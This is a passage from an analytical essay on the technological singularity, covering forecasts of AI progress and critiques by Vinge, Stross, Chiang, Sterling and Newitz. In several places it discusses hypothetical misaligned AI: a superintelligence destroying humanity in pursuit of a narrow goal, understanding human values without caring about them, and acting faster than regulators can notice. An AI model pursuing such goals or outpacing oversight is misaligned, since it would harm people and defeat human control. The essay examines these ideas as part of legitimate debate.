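Shalizi's 2025 essay gives the bluntest version of the view that models are summaries. He writes that language models have no goals and do not reason or plan, and that fearing them makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. By November 2026, six months after he and Farrell published their joint essay, an AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Claude Opus 5.5 had chosen experiments more efficiently than any of the experts in *TasteVal*. Finding a correct proof of a theorem nobody had proved is reasoning by any practical standard, so Shalizi is wrong that language models do not reason.

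A milder version of the claim is more plausible. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues expected that large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and make new connections across science. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar, likewise attributes the past decade's progress to models that learned to imitate vast collections of text and images, rather than to the discovery of a core of intelligence. Many new proofs combine ideas from different fields, which Patel says is true of AI's successes in mathematics, and a very good summary of all the fields would help in finding such combinations.

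But models no longer learn only by imitation. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can train a model to depart from the patterns of its source texts, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. A system that practises against a proof checker can learn from proofs that no person wrote. The word "summary" becomes a less accurate description of a model as it learns more this way.

The papers also do not settle whether AI systems are agents. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues called it fundamentally misconceived to discuss large models as intelligent agents, though they allowed that future systems could be agents. Evans signed that paper and, a year later, the one that describes AI agents copying themselves and dividing up subtasks. He can consistently hold that a model is a summary and that a company can build an agent from it by adding tools and instructions. What the agent can do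 without supervision matters more to the people who deal with it than whether it has beliefs.

Farrell and Shalizi's best answer to the results of 2026 is that mathematics differs from government because software can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a relief agency struck the right balance between the unemployed and the wider economy. Success in mathematics is therefore much stronger evidence against their account of what models are than against their account of what officials do.

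Their evidence about the industry's direction has held up less well. In August 2025, Farrell wrote in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down talk of AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has since reproduced a joint statement saying that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Executives' statements are weak evidence either way, but they no longer support Farrell.

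Farrell and Shalizi also complain that debate about AI still follows the science fiction of the 1990s. Compact adds that three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence kept people involved, and offers a Marxist explanation of why the fourth, independent machines, won out. In its view, people under capitalism tend to mistake the products of human labour for powers with a life of their own. This may explain why the idea is popular, but neither its appeal nor its origin in fiction shows that it is wrong.

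Another weakness is that Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict the future. They admit that a complex description, though more likely to be accurate than a simple argument, is often far less useful. They offer little help to a minister who must decide this year whether to prepare for very rapid change. They could answer that nobody in 1800 could have forecast the next century, and that a false forecast can do more harm than no forecast.

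Farrell and Shalizi's account still has testable consequences. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that AI is good at sorting public comments on a proposed rule into common themes but bad at noticing the one comment that raises a new problem. An agency could hide twenty such comments among ten thousand routine ones and count how many an AI system and experienced staff each find. If newer models found nearly all of them, the weakness would look temporary. If models kept missing them while improving on routine comments, that would be good evidence that the loss comes with any statistical summary.

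## Whether a singularity puts the future beyond prediction

Vinge thought that once minds greater than ours make the important decisions, people will be unable to foresee what those minds choose. This differs from the surprises of the nineteenth century, which came without any increase in human intelligence. His argument is strong for the details of what such minds would do but much weaker for the results, which people could often predict if they knew what the minds wanted. It is also hard to reconcile with the practice of predicting when the singularity will happen.

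### Greater minds, faster minds and chaotic weather

Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The argument is that anyone who could work out every decision of a greater mind in advance could make those decisions too, and would therefore be at least as intelligent. If greater minds shape history, people can't predict history either.

Speed alone would not put the future beyond prediction. Vinge called a mind like a person's that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". A person sped up a million times would live through a year in about half a minute, but would still want roughly what people want. If technology developed ten times as fast, a forecast that would have lasted ten years would last one, but it would cover as many inventions as before. "Strong superhumanity" describes a mind that differs in kind. To illustrate the difference,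 Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

Ordinary complexity limits prediction in a different way. Weather forecasts fail because small measurement errors grow. If the errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week, even for a superhuman forecaster.

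The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that future minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. In *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), he points out that every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other, given enough time. If the same is true of minds, people could still understand the history that faster minds made, but only "in extreme slow motion".

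This is a good argument against the existence of thoughts that people could not follow even in principle, but it does not help a forecaster much. If a mind thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, a person would need 27 years to follow one day of its thinking. People can also follow steps without understanding them. A patient person could carry out a chess program's calculations with pencil and paper and still have no idea why the move was good.

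### Share prices and grandmasters

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects that limits on prediction are not new. He argues that this definition would make the stock market and much of the weather perpetual singularities. Futurists also have a poor record. Few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most adults could read, and Szabo sees no reason to call such changes singularities. Elias similarly objects to Vinge's wording, arguing that having to discard a model is a much weaker condition than a singularity because scientists discard models whenever they find a simpler or more accurate one.

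One of Szabo's readers replied that people know a great deal about markets and weather. Shares tend to rise over the long run, and climate scientists argue about a few degrees of warming rather than thousands. After a singularity, the reader argued, it might be impossible to say whether there would still be any humans. The difference is real, because investors can use decades of share prices to estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, and nobody has such records for a world run by superhuman minds.

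The stock market is also a better example for Vinge than it first appears. Share prices are hard to predict largely because well-informed traders have already acted on what they could foresee. An ordinary investor therefore faces something like a greater mind, but can still predict some outcomes. If the same share costs $10 in London and $11 in New York, the investor can predict that someone will close the gap almost at once, without knowing who.

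In chess, it can be easier to predict who will win than which moves they will play. Suppose a beginner rated 1,000 plays a grandmaster rated 2,600. The grandmaster often has about thirty legal moves, and the beginner will frequently guess the wrong one. By the usual rating formula, however, the 1,600-point gap puts the odds at about ten thousand to one in the grandmaster's favour. A game between two beginners could go either way, so in this case the grandmaster's greater ability makes the outcome easier to predict.

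The beginner can predict that the grandmaster will win only because the grandmaster wants to win, the rules are fixed and the opponent is weak. If two grandmasters play each other, the beginner can only guess who will win. Similarly, if people knew a superhuman AI's goals and it had no equal rival, they could expect it to achieve them. They could also expect it to stay within physical limits such as the speed of light. Much of the supposed unpredictability therefore comes from not knowing what goals the machines will have or how many of them will compete, and people could learn something about both beforehand.

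### Prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, and Marxism was a main target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists typically make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses without conditions, but only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against mistaking trends for laws, because a trend can end when the conditions behind it change, as the acceleration of world population growth did in the 1960s.

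Popper's most relevant argument is that the course of history depends on discoveries, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. In a 1957 preface, he extended this argument to machines, arguing that neither a scientist nor a "calculating machine" can scientifically predict its own future results (quoted by the blogger naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*).

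If Popper is right, the limit on predicting discoveries existed long before AI and would apply to a superintelligence too. But it limits only predictions of what will be discovered, not of how fast discoveries will come or what effects they will have. Chip companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades without knowing in advance which inventions would make it possible. Popper would have called that a trend and pointed out that it could stop.

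The philosopher Mark Silcox applies this critique to Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a chapter of *Minding the Future* (Dainton, Slocombe and Tanyi, 2021). Popper distinguished prophecy from technological prediction. In his example, a warning that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, because nobody can prevent the typhoon, while a statement about how to build a shelter that will survive it is a technological prediction. Silcox places speculation about the singularity in a "border zone" between the two, because the singularity is supposed to be both a product of human ingenuity and a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

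The individual claims are easier to classify as conditional predictions or prophecies than the idea as a whole. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is conditional, and so is the result that software progress keeps accelerating if AI does all the research and returns stay above 1. Vinge's statement that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is a prophecy despite its "if", because he thought competition would keep governments from preventing it, even if they were united in their fear of it. Kurzweil's curve, which continues through wars and depressions, is also closer to prophecy.

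Some recent forecasters have moved in Popper's direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This condition makes the forecast more careful but also harder to refute. If a government slows AI down and the date passes, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met.

Perone (2017) objects only to the pretence that predictions about the singularity are scientific, not to the predictions themselves. He quotes a harsher verdict from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Perone's complaint has held up better, because METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic is at least a slight reason. Popper's two categories also leave little room for probabilities. A forecaster who gives an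 event a 30% chance does not claim to have found a law of history, and other people can check whether such events happen about 30% of the time. Popper's critique is therefore strong against claims of inevitability but weaker against forecasters who track their accuracy.

### Knowing the date but nothing after it

Someone can know when an event will happen without knowing what will follow, as parents know roughly when their child will be born but not what sort of person it will become. The difficulty with the singularity is how forecasters choose the date. Vinge extended the trend in computer hardware, which people had produced. If AI speeds up research before it surpasses people, progress in the last stretch before the date will depend partly on machines whose contribution is hard to foresee, which makes the date itself uncertain. Vinge partly accepted this, since he expected the decisive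 event to surprise even the researchers who caused it.

People who expect a singularity also describe what might follow it. Vinge described minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than people can speak, and he considered human extinction possible. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two detailed endings. The absolute claim that nothing beyond the singularity can be known usually comes with warnings, but anyone who accepted it would have no grounds for calling the singularity dangerous or for looking forward to it.

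### Long-range dates

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Elon Musk expected artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026.

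Sceptics have given dates too. Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054.

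| Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Only in some fields, with four years left |
| Musk | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2026 | Very likely wrong |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Ahead of people in some mathematics, behind in many jobs |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Too early to test |
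| Aaronson | Human-level AI | Centuries or millennia away | Looks far too late |
| AI researchers, median | A major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Happened in 2026 |

Vinge's window is still open, unlike von Foerster's date, but it spans 25 years. One of the signs Vinge expected before the singularity was large-scale technological unemployment, which has not appeared even though AI has become superhuman at some intellectual work.

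Aaronson had good reasons for caution. He compared human-level AI to famous problems in mathematics, where even the best researchers cannot tell how far they are from a solution. The comparison justifies uncertainty about the date, but it doesn't justify putting it centuries away. Yudkowsky made the same criticism in a comment under the post, writing that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were only five years away. As he acknowledged, his point doesn't support an early date either, because it means that people are poor at judging timing in both directions. Eighteen years later, an AI system proved a conjecture that carries Aaronson's name.

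### Forecasters who were too slow

Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated AI over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
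|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
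| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, but still much too low. He says this was partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he assumed the pace would fall partway back to the earlier trend. He also says he misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a comparable rise from 10% would reach about 20%, not 12%.

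The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would succeed with unsolved problems, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he includes his own failed forecasts, and the numbers are easy to check. A more serious limitation is that all the forecasts cover the same short period, so one unexpected acceleration could account for most of the errors. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

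These results strengthen the case for rapid progress, but not Vinge's case for a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. Forecasters misjudged systems that people had designed and could test, so their errors were the ordinary kind that Szabo had in mind.

### AI 2027 against events

In *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year and their median dates were later, though critics often treat 2027 as a firm prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and described the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

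In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, full coding automation would arrive 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21, in December 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

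The scenario for 2026 was right about technology and money but less so about politics. By August the forecasters estimated that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The chapter for mid-2026, in which China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring computing power, had not come true. Todd notes that the scenario gave the leading AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. A critic at Second Thoughts objects that the grading relies on measures remote from what AI can do in the real world. That objection is fair for benchmarks but less fair for revenue, since customers pay for work they find useful.

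The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. During 2025 they moved later, towards the more cautious view of FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had worked with them. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier model had. The following April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than expected.

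The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

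Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but these medians moved by a year or more in each direction within about twelve months, so they are not reliable to the year. In August, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong but have not determined why. They got their earliest new estimate, a median of February 2027, by keeping only the runs of the same model that match METR's figure, so whatever made the model fail may also affect this estimate. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All of them rely heavily on recent data from one company, but the forecast is specific enough to be tested soon. It will have been wrong if AI companies still need their human researchers at the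 end of 2027 and nobody has slowed development.

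## What science-fiction writers object to

Science-fiction writers did much to spread the idea of the singularity, and some became its sharpest critics. They had tried to build believable worlds around superhuman machines and knew where the idea made that difficult. Their objections are strong against the way enthusiasts picture life after a singularity but much weaker against the self-improvement loop. AI has also since done some things that these writers considered very unlikely.

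### Vinge's trouble with his own idea

A novelist needs characters whose plans a reader can follow, which is difficult if superhuman machines will soon make the important decisions. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable beings millions of years away, but now their extrapolations led to such beings in the near future. In a later version of the essay, Vinge added that writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them away from the plot.

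He used several of these tricks himself. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people wake from suspended animation after fifty million years and find that everyone else has gone. Stephens (2015) recounts in *The Technological Singularity* that the characters consider ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens as explanations. The novel's answer is that people learned to increase their own intelligence around 2200 and soon had goals that nobody from an earlier age could understand, and the reader never meets them. According to an interviewer for the convention Norwescon, the laws of physics in *A Fire Upon the Deep* vary across the galaxy and limit how far technology and intelligence can develop, with Earth in one of the slow regions.

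The wall is partly a problem of storytelling, because an author has to invent everything a character does, while a forecaster may only need to predict the outcome.

Vinge never gave up his thesis, but he examined how it might fail. In a 2005 talk, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he still considered it the most likely future short of a catastrophe. He wanted to look at the alternatives because only a world without a singularity gives people a reason to plan more than fifty years ahead.

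In Vinge's account of how the singularity could fail to happen, engineers never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop buying faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and research into new materials stagnates even though physics would allow more progress. Vinge called this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

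Three futures might follow:

- A return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, made more dangerous by environmental stress.
- A golden age, in which a smaller population lives well and people have thousands of years to experiment cautiously.
- A cycle of disasters and recoveries, which Vinge found much more plausible than the golden age.

By 2026 nearly all the evidence was against an Age of Failed Dreams. AI developers were using AI to write a large share of their software, and companies were buying chips as fast as factories could make them. This rules out the failure he described, but not a later one in which the software works and the singularity still does not happen.

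### Stross on minds, uploads and simulations

Many readers assumed that the British novelist Charles Stross expected a singularity because he had written *Accelerando*, a novel about one. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) said he did not. He said he could not prove that a sudden takeoff was impossible, and offered guesses about how likely it was.

Stross first objected to Vinge's account of AI, in which machines equivalent to people come before superhuman ones. He thought nobody would want to build machines equivalent to people. Human intelligence evolved to keep a body alive, and laziness, moods and private ambitions came with it. A company that pays for a machine wants useful work, so it will leave these traits out. A self-driving car, for example, should not argue about where to go. Developers would also have to ask whether switching off a conscious program was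 murder, and governments might restrict the work, as they do with research on human embryos. Stross therefore expected helpful machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

This was a good forecast of the AI that companies now sell. But Good's argument only requires a machine that is very skilled at designing machines, whether or not it has moods or ambitions. A company can tell an obedient AI to do AI research, and the ambition is then the company's. One of Stross's readers objected that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-willed AI tomorrow if they could. Another pointed out that Stross had considered only AI modelled on people. A commenter in the same discussion expected a new artificial mind to spend its first months making noise and trying to eat its left foot, as a baby does, but language models skipped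 that stage by learning from text.

Stross next discussed uploading, or copying a person's mind into software, which he did not consider obviously impossible. He suspected that the mind would be easier to copy than the body and surroundings it evolved to live with. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an uploaded person among AI programs to someone in a diving suit plodding among dolphins. He also predicted a religious war, because a working upload would suggest that there is no immortal soul. Several readers thought religions would adapt, as they have to modern medicine. These difficulties matter for Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines, but not for Good's loop, which does not require uploading.

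The last argument was about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a computer simulation run by a later civilisation. Stross objected that nobody inside the simulation could test this. Even if Bostrom's suggestion is right, it doesn't affect how fast technology changes. The argument belongs in the essay because Stross was also asking whether people should plan their lives around such ideas. He advised against it but did not rule any of the ideas out.

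### Corporations as slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross rejected the singularity "as a useful explanatory model of the future" and proposed learning from history instead. He argued that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs" that people have lived with for centuries. The law treats them as persons. They have goals, and they can replace any of their members, as a body replaces its cells. In Britain, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament to create a corporation until 1844, when a new law let them register a company for a fee.

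Stross compared corporations to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns the whole solar system into them. Whatever a company makes, it also needs revenue to avoid going bankrupt or being bought by a rival. It usually earns that money by making its product well, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead. Car companies need roads, fuel and favourable laws, so they lobby for them, and towns spread out until people can hardly live there without a car. Stross put the number of deaths from car accidents, a side effect of the industry's pursuit of sales, at about 1.25 million a year.

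The novelist Cory Doctorow wrote on Boing Boing (2017) that he shared this view of corporations, as did the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. An essay in Current Affairs later argued similarly that the paperclip story works better as a criticism of profit-seeking than as a warning about machines.

How far the comparison holds depends on the feature.

| Feature | Corporation | The superintelligence people fear |
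|---|---|---|
| Goals | Revenue, plus its product, expansion and whatever its managers want | Often a single fixed goal |
| Scale | Up to a few million employees | As many copies as the available computers can run |
| Lifespan | Typically under 20 years among large American companies, down from 60 in the 1950s | No natural limit |
| Speed | Limited by human thought and meetings | Possibly thousands of times faster |
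| Copying | Has to hire and train new people | Can duplicate a trained system almost at once |
| Quality of thought | Each idea has to occur to some employee | May have ideas that no person could |

The comparison holds for goals, though Stross himself pointed out that corporations have several at once. It is weaker for long life than it seems, because Stross's figures show corporate lifespans shrinking. His figures probably overstate the decline, since such counts usually cover only the years a company spends in a stock-market index, and a company may carry on under a new name after a rival buys it.

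Speed makes a larger difference. Suppose a plan takes a thousand decisions, each depending on the one before. A board that makes one decision a day needs almost three years, while a machine that makes one a minute finishes within 17 hours, before a journalist or a regulator has noticed anything. Hiring more people doesn't help the board much, because the decisions have to be made in order.

Scale is also a poor substitute for quality. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a hard-fought online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A company can achieve more than its members could alone, such as building an airliner that no single employee fully understands, but it does this by dividing the work into parts that people can understand.

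In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a 2018 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts that corporations and future superintelligences have something in common. He groups both with evolution and electoral politics as "non-human optimizers", which pursue one measure and neglect most of what people value. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has little reason to act on it. A superintelligence could likewise fully understand human values without caring about them. Alexander warns against taking the comparison much further.

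Corporations are therefore a better guide to what a badly designed AI might do than to how much power it would have. They also give little reassurance. Stross said that regulators often fail to control corporations, which he calls "slow AIs", and would do even worse against AI that changes faster than the law. He also said that companies keep employees only until software can do their jobs more efficiently. A company that had replaced most of its staff with AI would be faster and easier to copy than corporations have been so far, and it would still need revenue.

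### Chiang on projection

Chiang, best known for the story behind the film *Arrival*, began a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and wipes out humanity to grow more of them. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his explanation that technology executives believe such stories because their own companies grow as fast as they can, destroy their competitors and ignore the consequences. Chiang wrote that in imagining a superintelligence, they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

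He thought that the strawberry picker and the companies both lack insight, which he defined as the ability to recognise one's own condition. The people who run a company may have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He argued that a truly superintelligent machine ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own.

Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that anyone can make a charge of projection against anything. His example was black holes, which exist even though one could claim that Einstein's generation imagined them because star physicists suck up the funding of everyone around them. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the modern worry about AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

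Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI mainly as an illustration. On that reading the essay is hard to fault, but it doesn't address whether AI is dangerous. Its claim about insight does bear on that question, but it has a gap. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, and many still happily use contraception. Understanding where a goal came from doesn't force anyone to change it, so a machine could recognise that planting endless strawberries is absurd and keep doing it.

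A few readers drew the more useful conclusion that Chiang's criticism of companies is a reason to worry more about AI. The organisations most likely to build a superintelligence are companies under pressure to make money, so the habits he describes could affect how carefully they build it.

### The compiler that improves itself once

Chiang made a separate argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which the New Yorker published in 2021. According to Olsen's summary in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang found the idea of an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examined its assumptions.

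One of his examples is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Many compilers also rearrange the instructions to run faster. Since a compiler is a program too, it can translate its own code. Suppose that it halves the running time of everything it translates. After one pass over its own code, it runs twice as fast. A second pass produces exactly the same program as the first, because the compiler still applies the same tricks. In the returns formula, r falls to zero after one round.

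Further progress requires somebody to invent a new technique. Chiang thinks such inventions come from civilisations rather than individuals. People learn from one another and from earlier generations, and they build tools that help the next generation build better ones. In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries largely agrees about the role of civilisation, but replies that there is more than one way to reach the same result.

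The compiler is a good counterexample to the idea that a program becomes more intelligent simply by working on itself. But the AI systems of 2026 are unlike compilers because they can invent new techniques. An AI could, for example, discover a better way to rearrange instructions and add it to the compiler, which the compiler could not do itself. Claude Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments and the faster progress at Anthropic suggest that AI now supplies some of the ideas as well as the labour.

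The remaining claim, about civilisation, can mean two things. It may mean that no mind improves in isolation. An AI company fits this description, because it depends on other people's chips, texts and published research. Or it may mean that self-improvement can go no faster than civilisation has gone so far, which does not follow. Forethought estimates that one company's computers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI, about as many as there are researchers in a country like Britain. The copies would need no schooling, work around the clock and all be able to read the same result within minutes. If a civilisation improves itself because many researchers build on one another's work, a company that can add AI researchers by the thousand may have enough of them to speed up the process.

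Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and they have no factories, hospitals or telescopes of their own. Chiang's view would gain support if the ideas behind each new model came mostly from outside the company that built it. If the company's own AI systems supplied most of them, the loop of self-improvement would fit inside one firm, which would weaken his view.

### Sterling and the singularities that people got used to

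Bruce Sterling, a founder of cyberpunk, thought that a singularity might arrive and then turn out to be less final than predicted. The Long Now Foundation's summary of his 2004 talk, *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*, lists the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses as earlier developments that looked like singularities. The bomb came suddenly and seemed to open a new era, but became one problem among many. LSD seemed as if it would change the world, but mostly disappeared. Viruses multiplied exponentially, but only on computers.

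Sterling also complained that progress was uneven. Computer networks had grown wildly while water networks had not, and the world faced a shortage of water. If a singularity did come, he expected several messy ones on different schedules. He thought the people living afterwards would not feel they were "post" anything and would find most of their lives banal.

His examples are also uneven. LSD never had a feedback loop that could improve it, so its decline shows little about a technology that has one. The atomic bomb blended into ordinary life partly because nobody has used it in war since 1945, and that could still change quickly. But the prediction of separate singularities on separate schedules fits late 2026 quite well. AI has solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, while nurses and builders work much as they did before.

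The American novelist Terry Bisson went further and argued that the singularity had already happened, during his mother's lifetime. She grew up in Kentucky when the nearest city was an overnight trip by steamboat, and before she died her daughter telephoned her from Thailand. He thought the curve had flattened since then, and that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". Bisson uses his mother's story to make the same case as Shalizi, but shows more clearly how one person lived through the change. The first AI proof of an open conjecture later refuted his remark about computers.

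### Newitz on potato chips and penicillin

Annalee Newitz, a journalist who later became a novelist, once met a believer who claimed that potato chips would taste sublime after the singularity. In the 2010 Gizmodo article *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*, Newitz called this a failure to imagine how technology changes society. The believer's future just had more of what people already liked.

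Newitz's counterexample is penicillin. It cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but then bacteria evolved resistance and caused infections new to doctors. Industrial machinery followed a similar course. Pamphlets had promised an age of leisure, but in the 1840s Friedrich Engels found the workers of Manchester living among pollution in overcrowded streets. Such technologies also change what people want. Much of today's effort goes into undoing the effects of industry, a goal that would have made little sense to the inventors of industrial machinery.

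Newitz exaggerates in saying that penicillin left people just as vulnerable as before, since infections kill far fewer people in rich countries than they did in the 1930s. The essay's title is also stronger than its argument. Newitz calls penicillin and electricity "Singularity-level" technologies and says industry changed the planet almost beyond recognition, so the essay argues only against expecting such technologies to bring paradise. Vinge never expected paradise either, and thought the human era might end.

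Growth curves still leave out side effects. If AI brought a century of new medicines and materials in a decade, it could also bring a century of side effects. Some of these would take as long to appear as they do now. If a drug harms people only after fifteen years of use, designing it faster wouldn't reveal the harm any sooner. People could adopt several generations of a technology before learning what was wrong with the first.

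### The rapture of the nerds

Sterling, Newitz and Stross all compare the singularity to religion. Sterling used the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief among some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven before the world ends. He was describing people who wait for the singularity and see no need to win votes or raise money, because they take a smooth curve on a graph as proof that it will come. Newitz compares the singularity to heaven. Stross calls transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, a "warmed-over Christian heresy" and traces it to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov.

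The usual reply is that a belief's resemblance to religion does not make it false. Pythagoras led a religious brotherhood, but that does not make the Pythagorean theorem wrong. Engineers use Tsiolkovsky's equation to put satellites into orbit, whatever he thought about the resurrection of the dead. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter responds to two critics who call belief in the singularity mere faith, saying that if they think the singularity is improbable, they should simply argue that.

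The comparison still has some value. People may accept an idea because it promises immortality or gives their lives a place in a great story, which makes the number of believers weaker evidence that the idea is true. A sceptic can reasonably discount the enthusiasm of someone who hopes to live for ever, but that is no reason to discount METR's figures, which do not depend on anyone's hopes.

Current Affairs makes a related complaint about what it calls a new version of Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity seems to outweigh every other problem, so the evidence hardly matters. The complaint is fair to anyone who reasons this way, because they have stopped asking whether the singularity is likely. It does not apply to people who put the chance at 30% and give their reasons.

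Stross's best version of the religious objection is that the usual account of the singularity has many places where the phrase "and then a miracle happens" would fit. A critic can look for these gaps without mentioning religion. Good's argument had one between the first machine and all its successors, where economists have since put a quantity that they can try to measure. Another lies between a brilliant AI and an economy full of robots, where much of the case still rests on assumptions.

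### What a story can add to a model

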